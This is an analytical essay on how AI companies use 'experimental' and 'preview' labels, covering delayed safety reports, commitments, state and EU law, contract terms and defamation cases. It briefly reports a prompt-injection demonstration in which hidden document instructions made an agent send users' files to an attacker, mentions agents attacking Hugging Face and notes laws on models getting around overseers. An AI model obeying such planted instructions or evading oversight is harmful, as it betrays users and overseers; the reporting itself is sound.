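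Google had tested the feature extensively, and people had used it billions of times in Search Labs. "There's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature," it wrote. That is true, but it is also a reason to add users more slowly. Google was in effect saying that a broad release provides information its trial could not, but it said so only after the release had gone badly.

Google said that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview had produced a violation of its content policies, which cover harmful or obscene material. An answer can be wrong without breaking these policies, so this figure is not an error rate. At that rate, a billion different queries would produce up to about 140 violations.

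Willison (2024) reported hearing AI companies use the term "screenshot attacks" for faults whose main risk is an embarrassing screenshot. This may explain part of the difference between the launches, because few people treat a chatbot on its own website as an authority, but Google had spent 25 years teaching people to trust the top of its results page. A small note saying the technology was experimental could do little to change that habit. OpenAI had hardly changed its language after ChatGPT's mistakes, while Google had made its language more careful after Bard's first one. With AI Overviews, Google dropped much of that caution just as the audience grew.

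### Previews that people pay for

Companies now use preview labels for products they sell to large audiences. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview, first to people who paid $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro and soon afterwards to the far larger group on the $20 plan. OpenAI told developers from the start that it might not keep the model in its API, and removed it in July. In this case the label was useful to customers, because a business that believed it would have avoided depending on the model.

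Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that can read and change files on a person's computer, as a research preview in January 2026. Anthropic first offered it to subscribers paying at least $100 a month, and within days to those on the $20 plan. The company warned that the agent could delete files and that attackers might plant instructions in the material it reads. Two days after the launch, the security company PromptArmor showed that a document with hidden instructions could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker. PromptArmor said that a researcher had already reported the underlying weakness in an earlier Claude product and that Anthropic had not fixed it.

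Anthropic's warning was specific and correct, but the company was asking subscribers to guard against hidden instructions in documents, which few of them can recognise. If PromptArmor was right, Anthropic did not discover this fault through the preview, because it already knew of it.

### "Too powerful to release"

Telling the public that a model is too capable for everyone to have can help a company's image at least as much as a modest preview label. A company that says its model could break into banks is also saying that the model is very good at its work. Restricting access makes the model scarce and the company look responsible. The company may be sincere, though, since a developer that really had found such a danger would have to say much the same thing and restrict access in the same way.

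The suspicion dates back at least to GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the larger versions in 2019, then published them after the feared consequences apparently did not occur, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg also reported in its investigation that some people in the field regard talk of uncontrollable future AI as marketing that draws attention away from the ordinary harms of existing products.

When OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd to debate the decision, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as evidence of a real risk to the public, but said OpenAI had not released enough information to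 show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision and wanted independent oversight of such choices. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield was more impatient, saying "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

The timing of Anthropic's 30 November announcement of a delay invited more suspicion. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* notes that it came two weeks after the company's stock-market debut, the largest in history. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 per cent on the day of the announcement, but the newspaper describes this as a rebound from a fall the week before, and one day's price cannot show that investors were rewarding the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

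If a company loses sales or part of its lead by delaying a release, the delay is better evidence of real concern than a warning alone. It doesn't prove concern, because the company may value the good publicity more than what it loses. Outside tests of the dangerous ability would help more, since they could show whether the company had exaggerated it. If the danger turned out to be real, the restriction would be justified even though the announcement was also good advertising.

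### What experiments show

Researchers have studied descriptions of AI systems and warnings about errors much more than the labels "beta" and "research preview". Their results apply to preview labels only indirectly.

The best evidence on expectations comes from *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020). In the study, 260 people talked with a person they were told was an AI. Some first read a description that suggested low competence, such as a comparison to a toddler, and others read one that suggested high competence. The people playing the AI did not know which description a participant had seen. Participants who expected less rated the AI more favourably afterwards and were more willing to use it again. In a further study, though, people who had not yet tried an AI were drawn to the ones that sounded competent.

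A company would like to attract people with an impressive product and then lower their expectations before they use it. The label "An early experiment by Google" may do both, because Google's name suggests quality and calling the product an early experiment gives the company an excuse if it works poorly.

Specific information can improve acceptance too. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested an assistant that detected meeting requests in emails and was right only half the time. Users accepted it significantly more readily when the researchers prepared them for its imperfections, for example by stating its accuracy. This is good for an honest company, but a warning can also make people more content with a bad product.

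The form of a warning affects whether it makes people more careful. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar and colleagues asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of a language model's answers, some of which contained invented material. A warning about possible inaccuracies helped participants detect the invented material without significantly reducing their belief in the accurate answers.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt about an answer in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. If a small change in wording matters this much in a warning about one answer, a label on the whole product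 may have very little effect.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports less encouraging results. Its 400 participants answered questions alone, then saw a language model's advice and could change their answers. The researchers tested three measures against excessive trust, including a disclaimer. These reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad, so some people also rejected correct advice.

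Large-scale data on warnings exist for other software. In the field study *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt observed more than 25 million security warnings in two web browsers. Users ignored about a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections, but 70 per cent of Chrome's. Users were not randomly assigned to a browser, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. Both browsers interrupted people at the moment of danger, whereas a "beta" label next to a logo does not.

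None of these studies measured whom people blame after a failure. Google's leaders believed the public would forgive an "experiment," which is plausible given what Khadpe and colleagues found about expectations. But people's satisfaction after a pleasant conversation is weak evidence that they would forgive an injury.

### When a name becomes deceptive

Advertising law limits how a company can describe its product. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their decisions. In 2024 it announced a settlement with DoNotPay, which had sold a chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

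The clearest case involving a product's name is Tesla, which sold driver-assistance systems called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" that both required drivers to pay attention at all times. Until 2024 it also labeled Full Self-Driving "beta", having sold it to hundreds of thousands of drivers for up to $15,000. The label and the instructions conflicted with the name, which suggested that the car could already drive itself.

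*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) shows that a system's name can affect what drivers think is safe. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, asked about 2,000 drivers what they thought was safe to do with five driver-assistance systems, giving them the systems' names but not the makers. For Autopilot, 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33 per cent for the other four.

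In July 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses companies that make and sell cars in the state, accused Tesla of misleading advertising, citing the feature names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla's website told buyers that the features required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The DMV argued that this disclaimer contradicted the names and did not cure the deception. Tesla argued, among other things, that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting.

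An administrative judge sided with the California DMV over the names of Tesla's driver-assistance systems and proposed suspending the company's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV adopted the decision in December 2025 but put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before the sales suspension would take effect. Tesla had already renamed the more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and that it would not suspend either licence. Tesla has since sued to overturn the finding.

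The case rested on rules for car makers and dealers, so it does not bind the seller of a chatbot. The DMV's reasoning could still apply to an AI company that advertises a tool as an expert and calls it a preview in smaller type. A label that understates a product's quality is harder to attack because it warns consumers. But if a company falsely says it is running a trial, people may reasonably believe that somebody is checking the results for them.

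### Signs of a real trial

Anyone can compare the label with what the company does. The company gives something up when it caps users or sets an end date, so either step is better evidence of a real trial than the word "experiment".

| Sign | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Bard, March 2023 | AI search in Search Labs, May 2023 | AI Overviews, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on who can use it | No cap | Sign-up, US and UK | Sign-up, US | Everyone in the US |
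| Users choose to take part | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| End date | None | None | December 2023, later removed | None |
| Published conditions for ending it | None | None | None | None |
| Monitoring | Feedback forms and a content filter | Feedback and human evaluation | Feedback | Feedback and outside reports |

Published conditions are the rarest sign and probably the most useful. Without them, a company can declare any result a success.

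Monitoring is the easiest part of a trial to claim. A feedback button shows only that the company can receive complaints. A report of how many conversations the company checked, what it found and what it changed would be better evidence. An end date also means little if the company can quietly remove it, as Google did, so the product should switch off on that date unless somebody publicly decides to extend the trial.

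The pharmacy could announce that its chatbot is open to 20,000 volunteers until 30 June, that pharmacists will read 10,000 of the conversations, and that it will close the trial early if they find four serious errors. It could also promise to publish the number of serious errors in July, whatever the result. Customers would then know what the pharmacy meant by "experiment", and in July they could check whether it had kept its promise.

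## How a label can delay safety reports and legal duties

Most AI rules that require developers to publish safety information start that duty at "release" or "deployment". Developers usually publish the information in a model card or system card, a report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. If a rule doesn't define "release" or "deployment", the developer can postpone the duty by choosing what to call the product.

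Suppose a developer opens a chatbot to the public as "experimental" on 1 March, renames it a "preview" on 1 April and declares it generally available on 1 June. A safety report due when outsiders can first use the chatbot must appear on 1 March, but one due when the product is finished can wait until 1 June. At 10 million conversations a day, people would have used the chatbot for about 920 million conversations before anyone outside the company could read the test results.

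### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, reports in its timeline *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that anyone could use the model for free from that day. TIME reported that within days Google had rolled the model out to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Google said it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

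Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, told them on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson said Google had tested the model before releasing it. The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told the news site TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental". According to TIME's summary of her explanation, Google releases such models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them, then publishes a card about the tests it has already run when it launches the production version.

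A release to hundreds of millions of people is not limited in any ordinary sense. Doshi's explanation also implies that Google already had test results and was choosing when to publish them. Google could have published a short, dated card and replaced it later, as it does now when it updates a model. That would have addressed the reasonable argument for waiting, which is that a card could soon be out of date if a model changes every week.

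The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Google had published no card or report for the experimental version, but by then it was offering a "preview" of the model, which PauseAI describes as essentially the same. If so, the main change that prompted the card was the new label. The card had six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with only a brief section on safety tests. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available.

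Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that the card might be thin because Google hadn't finished its safety tests, or because it had adopted a policy of withholding results until all its users had the model (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The first would be worse for safety, but outsiders couldn't tell which was true. A card published on the first day would have settled the question.

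On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document detailing specific tests. It described "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. People who defend computer systems would have had good reason to want that finding on release day. A longer report followed in late June.

### The promise Google made in Seoul

The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out voluntary promises that Google and 15 other organisations made in May 2024. They agreed to assess a model's risks at several points, including "before deploying that model or system", and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, and to "explain how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks. A company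 may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The text does not define "deploying" and sets no deadline for the public reports.

On 29 August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google of breaking these commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, lists 63 parliamentarians as signatories. They wrote that calling a system "experimental" did not release Google from its obligations, because a system that anyone on the internet can use is "deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name the government agencies and independent testers involved in each release.

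Google had rejected a similar charge in April, when a spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". In August it told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and others. It also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but it acknowledged that the AI Security Institute got the model only after the public release.

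The lawmakers' interpretation of "deployed" was better, but their charge that the card came too late is hard to prove because the text sets no deadline. Their complaint about outside testers was stronger. Google did not answer direct questions about government testing in April, and it did not name testers until about five months after the release. PauseAI similarly says that Google violated the spirit of the commitment to assess risks before deployment, but explicitly violated the commitment to explain outsiders' involvement. Google could reply that it eventually explained their involvement, and that "as appropriate" let it decide whom to involve before release.

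An older promise fits the case better. At the White House in 2023, Google agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. It is hard to argue that a free chatbot open to everybody isn't a public release. But the promise included no deadline for the reports, and nobody could enforce it.

### What Google does now

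Google has since become faster at publishing safety reports, including for previews. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, dates the card for Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November 2025, the day Google launched the model as a preview. The same month, before the model was generally available, the company published a separate, more detailed report on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, called the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

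Two cases leave some doubt about how far the change goes. Gemini 4 Argon's card is dated 13 October 2026, about when Google widened access beyond the vetted security partners who had received the model first. The list shows only the latest update, so it doesn't show whether the partners had an earlier card. Gemini 2.0 Pro has no card because, according to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only". A model that never leaves the experimental stage may therefore never get a card, even if many people use it.

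### Deep Research and other late reports

OpenAI published one safety report late without relying on a preview label. It released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025, at first only to subscribers on the $200-a-month plan (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Unveils AI Research Tool After DeepSeek Disruption*, 2025). It published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on 25 February, the same day it opened the tool to subscribers on the $20 plan (Willison, 2025).

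According to the card, OpenAI rigorously tested the tool's safety before launching it to the first group. Those customers still used it for about three weeks without a report. The timing suggests that OpenAI thought only the second, larger release needed a card, although it may just have happened to finish the card that week.

The tool ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI did not release under its own name until April. Customers were therefore using a form of o3 in a product more than ten weeks before OpenAI published its safety report on o3. The blog post *We're in Deep Research* called launching the tool without a safety report "strongly against the spirit" of the White House and Seoul promises. If OpenAI had said that the promises covered the release of models but not of products built on them, it could have used that as another way to delay a report, without calling anything experimental.

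In April 2025 OpenAI used a different distinction, saying it would publish no safety report on GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model", while promoting it as more capable than GPT-4o. xAI, another signatory in Seoul, released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report on it by late August. Defining "deployment" would have made Google's position on Gemini harder to defend, but it would not have helped with GPT-4.1, where OpenAI's argument depended on the word "frontier".

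### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first US state law on the most powerful AI models to define when developers' duties begin. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

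*California SB 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a frontier model "available to a third party" for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It excludes access that a developer gives a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. The definition does not mention payment, the number of users or what the developer calls the product. If the law had been in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, and Google had used enough computing power in training for the law to apply, the report would have been due on 25 March.

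The exclusion for evaluation is useful because, without it, a developer that let METR test an unfinished model would have to publish a report before the tests that the report should describe. But it also gives a company an argument for delay, because the company can say that a release is meant to collect feedback and improve the model, as Google said of its experimental releases. A court would probably not accept this argument for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, most of whom want help with their own work. Still, "primary purpose" is a matter of judgement, and the exclusion doesn't limit the number of evaluators.

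Frequent updates raise a similar problem. A developer might change a preview every week and say that no single change was substantial, even though the model is very different after three months. The safest practice would be to compare each version with the last one that had a report, not with last week's version.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it applies only to companies that develop foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that merely uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. The pharmacy chain would therefore not have to report on the model behind its chatbot.

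The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the amended version of the law. The original version treated a developer's own use of a model as deployment, with exceptions for training and evaluation, but the amendment repealed that article before it took effect. The replacement largely follows California's law, so in New York, too, the report is probably due only when someone outside the company gets access. New York appears to have given up one of the few legal definitions that would have covered internal use directly.

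The penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum in New York at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the earlier version. California's limit is $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The company may gain more than that by launching three weeks before a rival. The threat of public embarrassment is probably the stronger incentive to comply.

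### The European Union

The EU's AI Act attaches most of a developer's duties to "placing on the market", which means first supplying an AI system or general-purpose model commercially in the EU, even for free. As in California, the definition does not depend on whether the company considers the product finished. For an AI system, duties can also begin with "putting into service", which includes a company's first use of the system for its own purposes.

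Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point, but not "testing in real world conditions", meaning a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation. Without that limit, a company could put a product into ordinary use and claim the exemption by calling the launch a test.

The Act has a separate procedure for real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. Under Article 60, a developer that wants to try this software on real job applicants must submit a plan to the national authority and get approval, although in some countries 30 days without a reply counts as approval. The test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Applicants must normally give informed consent and may withdraw at any time. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the software's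 decisions, so that a wrongly rejected applicant can still be considered.

If the developer meets all the conditions, the trial does not count as placing the software on the market. Such a trial resembles a drug trial much more closely than an ordinary AI preview does. Article 60 would not help the developer of a free "experimental" chatbot for the general public, because the release has no approved plan or end date and a general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system.

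Approval of a test postpones some of the Act's duties, but the developer remains responsible for accidents. Article 60 makes the provider or prospective provider liable for any damage caused during the test, under the ordinary liability law of the EU and the member states. Article 57 has a similar rule for regulatory sandboxes, which are trials that a public authority supervises.

Not all of the Act applies yet. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules,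 such as medical devices. Article 60 is in a different chapter from those duties, and the postponement does not appear to have changed its start date of 2 August 2026.

A developer of recruitment software currently has little reason to use the testing procedure, because it can sell the software without meeting the main requirements. It may even want an early market date, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless the developer later changes the design significantly. Such a developer would be better off calling its product a release than a trial.

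### Three releases under each definition

The results below cover three cases and assume the model is large enough for each law to apply. The first is a free chatbot that anyone can use and that its developer calls "experimental". The second is a preview for 50 vetted firms. The third is a model that only the developer's own staff use.

| Rule | Free public "experimental" chatbot | Preview for 50 vetted firms | Internal use only |
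|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Deployed in the ordinary sense, but the text has no definition and no deadline for a report | Unsettled | Unsettled for reports; the promise to assess risks also covers development |
| California's SB 53 | Report due at launch | Report due if the firms mainly use the model for their own work, but not if they mainly evaluate it; unsettled if they do both | No public report, but a large developer's safety framework must cover the risks |
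| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably no public report |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties apply from the launch in the EU | Duties probably apply once a firm in the EU uses the model in its business; unsettled if the firms only test it | Most duties do not apply; unsettled if the developer's products depend on the model |
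| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, main duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Duties apply if the chatbot's intended purpose is high-risk | Duties apply to a high-risk system unless an approved test covers the trial | Duties apply if the developer uses the system for a high-risk purpose, such as choosing its own staff |

The word "experimental" does not change the results in the first column under any of the laws. A company that wanted to delay its report would have a better chance if it limited access and described the recipients as evaluators.

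If the 50 firms were banks that used the model to look for security flaws in their own software and sent the developer a weekly list of its mistakes, they would be evaluating the model and using it at the same time. The arrangement would look like deployment if they paid for access, relied on the results and had no end date for the test. It would look like evaluation if the developer gave them a set of test problems and forbade them to use the answers in their business. Most restricted previews probably fall between the two, and a regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples.

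The developer can send test results privately to the 50 firms, so they also need a public report less than a chatbot's 100 million users do. But the firms' customers cannot read a private report, nor can outside researchers who might find a mistake in it. A sensible compromise would be for the developer to publish a short notice when the preview begins and a full report before widening access.

### Starting the duties at internal use

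The last column of the table matters most to those who, like METR, think a model can be dangerous before release. Under Amodei's proposed law, the duty to assess a model would begin well before launch.

Existing laws contain parts of this idea. DLA Piper notes that the safety framework California requires must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Large developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of these risks, every three months unless they have set another reasonable schedule. This duty applies whether or not a model has been released, though the public doesn't see the summaries.

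The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 computing operations in training. This duty can arise long before anyone outside the company uses the model. According to recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, most other duties for such models do not apply when the use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exception covers a model used mainly to help build the next one. The developer could call that use purely internal, while a regulator could answer that the company's future products depend on it.

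Google already reviewed safety cases for models with certain dangerous abilities before launching them externally. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google would also do this before large-scale internal deployment of models that are highly capable at AI research. The policy is voluntary, and Google decides what counts as large-scale.

A legal duty would need a clearer boundary, because developers run a model thousands of times during training, and a report on every version would be useless. Lawmakers could base it on OpenAI's distinction between research in a closed sandbox and internal deployment. The duty could begin when employees start using the model for ordinary work, when it can act on systems outside the sandbox, or when it starts to help train a successor. An inspector could check the company's records for each of these events,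 whatever the company calls the project.

If the developer published the whole report at that stage, thieves might learn which weights are worth stealing and rivals might learn how far the developer has got. The developer could instead give a regulator the full report when internal use begins, then publish a version without details that would help an attacker when the first outsiders get access. Employees who believed the company had started using the model without reporting it would also need a legally protected way to tell the regulator, since nobody outside the company would know that the model existed.

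## What the label changes in contracts and in court

Calling an AI product "experimental" makes little difference under laws on safety reports, but it matters in contracts. AI developers write their standard terms so that a preview label cancels most of the promises they make to paying customers. Judges are freer to disregard the label. How much it helps a developer in court depends on who was hurt, what kind of claim they bring, and whether the developer also gave a real warning.

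### Terms for previews and finished products

In the May 2025 edition of its services agreement, OpenAI promises business customers that a finished service will match its documentation "in all material respects". It makes no such promise for beta services, which include previews. Beta services may be less reliable, may come without support and have not gone through the same security measures and audits. OpenAI accepts no liability for them. According to ConductAtlas' *No liability for Beta Services* (2026), an entry in a database of companies' terms, this exclusion of liability was still in the edition dated 1 January 2026.

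Anthropic and Google accept limited liability for previews. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap it at the lesser of $1,000 and the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. For finished services, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* set the cap at 12 months' fees. Google Cloud's *Conditions spécifiques des Services*, the French edition of its terms as of November 2025, cap liability for previews at the lesser of $25,000 and the contract's normal limit. That normal limit is also 12 months' fees, according to ConductAtlas.

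| | Finished service | Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Promises about quality | OpenAI: matches its documentation. Anthropic: "as is". Google Cloud: a service-level agreement where one applies | All three: "as is" |
| Indemnity | All three: for claims about intellectual property, with exceptions | None |
| Limit on liability | All three: 12 months' fees, with exceptions | OpenAI: no liability. Anthropic: at most $1,000. Google Cloud: at most $25,000, with exceptions |
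| Support and changes | OpenAI: notice of an update that materially reduces what the service does, and a right to leave. Anthropic: 30 days' notice before it ends the contract without cause | OpenAI and Google Cloud: possibly no support, and changes without notice. Anthropic: "temporary" |
| Permitted uses | Customers may build products for their own users | OpenAI: offered for testing and evaluation. Anthropic: may not suit production use. Google Cloud: testing only, with many exempted models |

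Suppose the pharmacy chain pays a developer $600,000 a year and a fault causes the chain $400,000 in direct losses. If the service is finished and the chain can prove a breach of contract, it could recover the full $400,000 under the limit. For a preview, it could recover at most $25,000 from Google or $1,000 from Anthropic, and nothing from OpenAI. This assumes that a court enforces the terms as written.

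The lost indemnity has limited bearing on safety because it covers claims that the service or its output infringes somebody's intellectual property. Google Cloud limits its indemnity to "generally available versions" of its models. The developer may have to pay the pharmacy's legal costs if the finished chatbot copies a page from a copyrighted drug guide, but the indemnity does not cover a claim that the chatbot recommended a lethal dose, whether or not the product is finished. OpenAI's agreement also requires customers to cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims related to their own applications.

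A generally available product does not come with a promise of accuracy either. OpenAI makes business customers solely responsible for checking whether output is accurate enough for their purposes, and Anthropic declines to promise that even a finished service is accurate. If the pharmacy waited for the finished version, it would get a higher limit on damages but still have no assurance that the doses were correct.

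Google still bars commercial use of generative AI previews by default, but it now exempts many models on its enterprise platform, including Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic used to tell customers that beta services "are not suitable for production use", but now says they "may not be" suitable.

One of Google Cloud's restrictions protects people other than the customer. Its November 2025 terms barred customers from using a preview to process personal data unless Google gave written permission. Without that permission, the pharmacy could test a preview with invented patients but not with real prescriptions.

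Many products also combine finished and unfinished parts. In May 2026 Google Cloud clarified that using a preview component inside a generally available service does not cancel Google's "unrelated commitments" for that service. If the pharmacy adds a preview of voice input to a finished chatbot, it presumably keeps its normal rights when the text search fails. A failure caused by the two parts interacting would be harder to classify.

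### Whom the terms bind

Courts usually enforce such terms between businesses, because a company can read them, negotiate, buy insurance or go elsewhere. They make exceptions for serious wrongdoing. California law governs Anthropic's business contracts outside Europe, and section 1668 of the state's Civil Code voids terms that exempt someone from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. A $1,000 limit would therefore do little to protect a developer that knowingly misled the pharmacy about a dangerous fault.

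Consumers accept similar terms when they open an account. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) incorporate the service terms, so the "as is" rule for previews also applies to individuals who use ChatGPT, although people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain have a separate contract. But many countries limit what a consumer can sign away. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot exclude liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence. In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, states that a seller's disclaimer does not block an otherwise valid product liability claim for personal injury.

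The arbitration clause in OpenAI's consumer terms may affect an American consumer more than the disclaimer does. In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge and jury. Arbitrators' decisions are usually confidential and do not bind later courts, so even a consumer's win may do little to settle the legal effect of a preview label.

A bystander such as the father has not agreed to any terms, so he would sue under tort law, which covers wrongs that do not depend on a contract. The pharmacy's contract with the developer could still determine which of them ultimately pays.

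### Defamation and *Walters v. OpenAI*

Warnings have most clearly helped an AI developer against defamation claims. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant was at fault in communicating a false statement of fact that harms the claimant's reputation.

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters, who had nothing to do with the case, sued OpenAI in Georgia. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the court first refused to dismiss his claim, without giving reasons. The ABA Journal reported that Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, after the two sides exchanged evidence.

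She gave three independent grounds:

1. **No statement of fact.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts", according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and he had seen repeated warnings about mistakes.
2. **No fault.** Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. He therefore could not show "actual malice" either, which requires that a defendant knew a statement was false or was aware that it was probably false.
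3. **No damages.** Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him. As Dickstein and Pete (2025), in *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, explain, this also defeated his argument that the court should presume harm because ChatGPT had accused him of a crime. He could not get punitive damages, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The warnings mattered most to the first ground, but other facts also supported it. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The lawsuit also postdated ChatGPT's training data. In the passage that Goldman quotes, the judge relied on disclaimers about "mistaken output" and on Riehl's past experience, not on a label such as "research preview". Each ground was sufficient, so OpenAI would have won even if the judge had given the warnings no weight.

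Walters had objected that disclaimers should not be enough. He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins by admitting that a story may not be true, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). The objection is fair, since a listener may believe the gossip anyway. The court's answer applies only to a reader like Riehl, who had good reason to doubt what he read and soon checked it. According to a commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, one benefit of the outcome is that it rewards AI companies for disclosing their products' problems. A developer that buried its warning in the terms of use would have a weaker case than one whose warning readers notice.

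Suits against other companies lack some of the facts that helped OpenAI. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said he took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Unlike Walters, Starbuck said he had told the company about the error months earlier, which would make it harder for Meta to deny fault. Meta settled in August 2025, so no court decided whether its disclaimers would have protected it. Starbuck sued Google over similar statements that October.

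Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost customers as a result, while Walters admitted he had lost nothing. Someone who looks up a local business may also be less suspicious than a journalist who has already caught ChatGPT inventing things. *Walters* is a trial court ruling, so it does not bind the judges in any of these cases.

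### Why "experimental" is a poor warning

A warning can defeat a defamation claim because it changes how a reader understands the words. A wrong dose can damage a patient's kidneys with or without a warning, so in a claim for physical injury, a warning helps the developer only if it gave people a realistic chance to avoid the harm.

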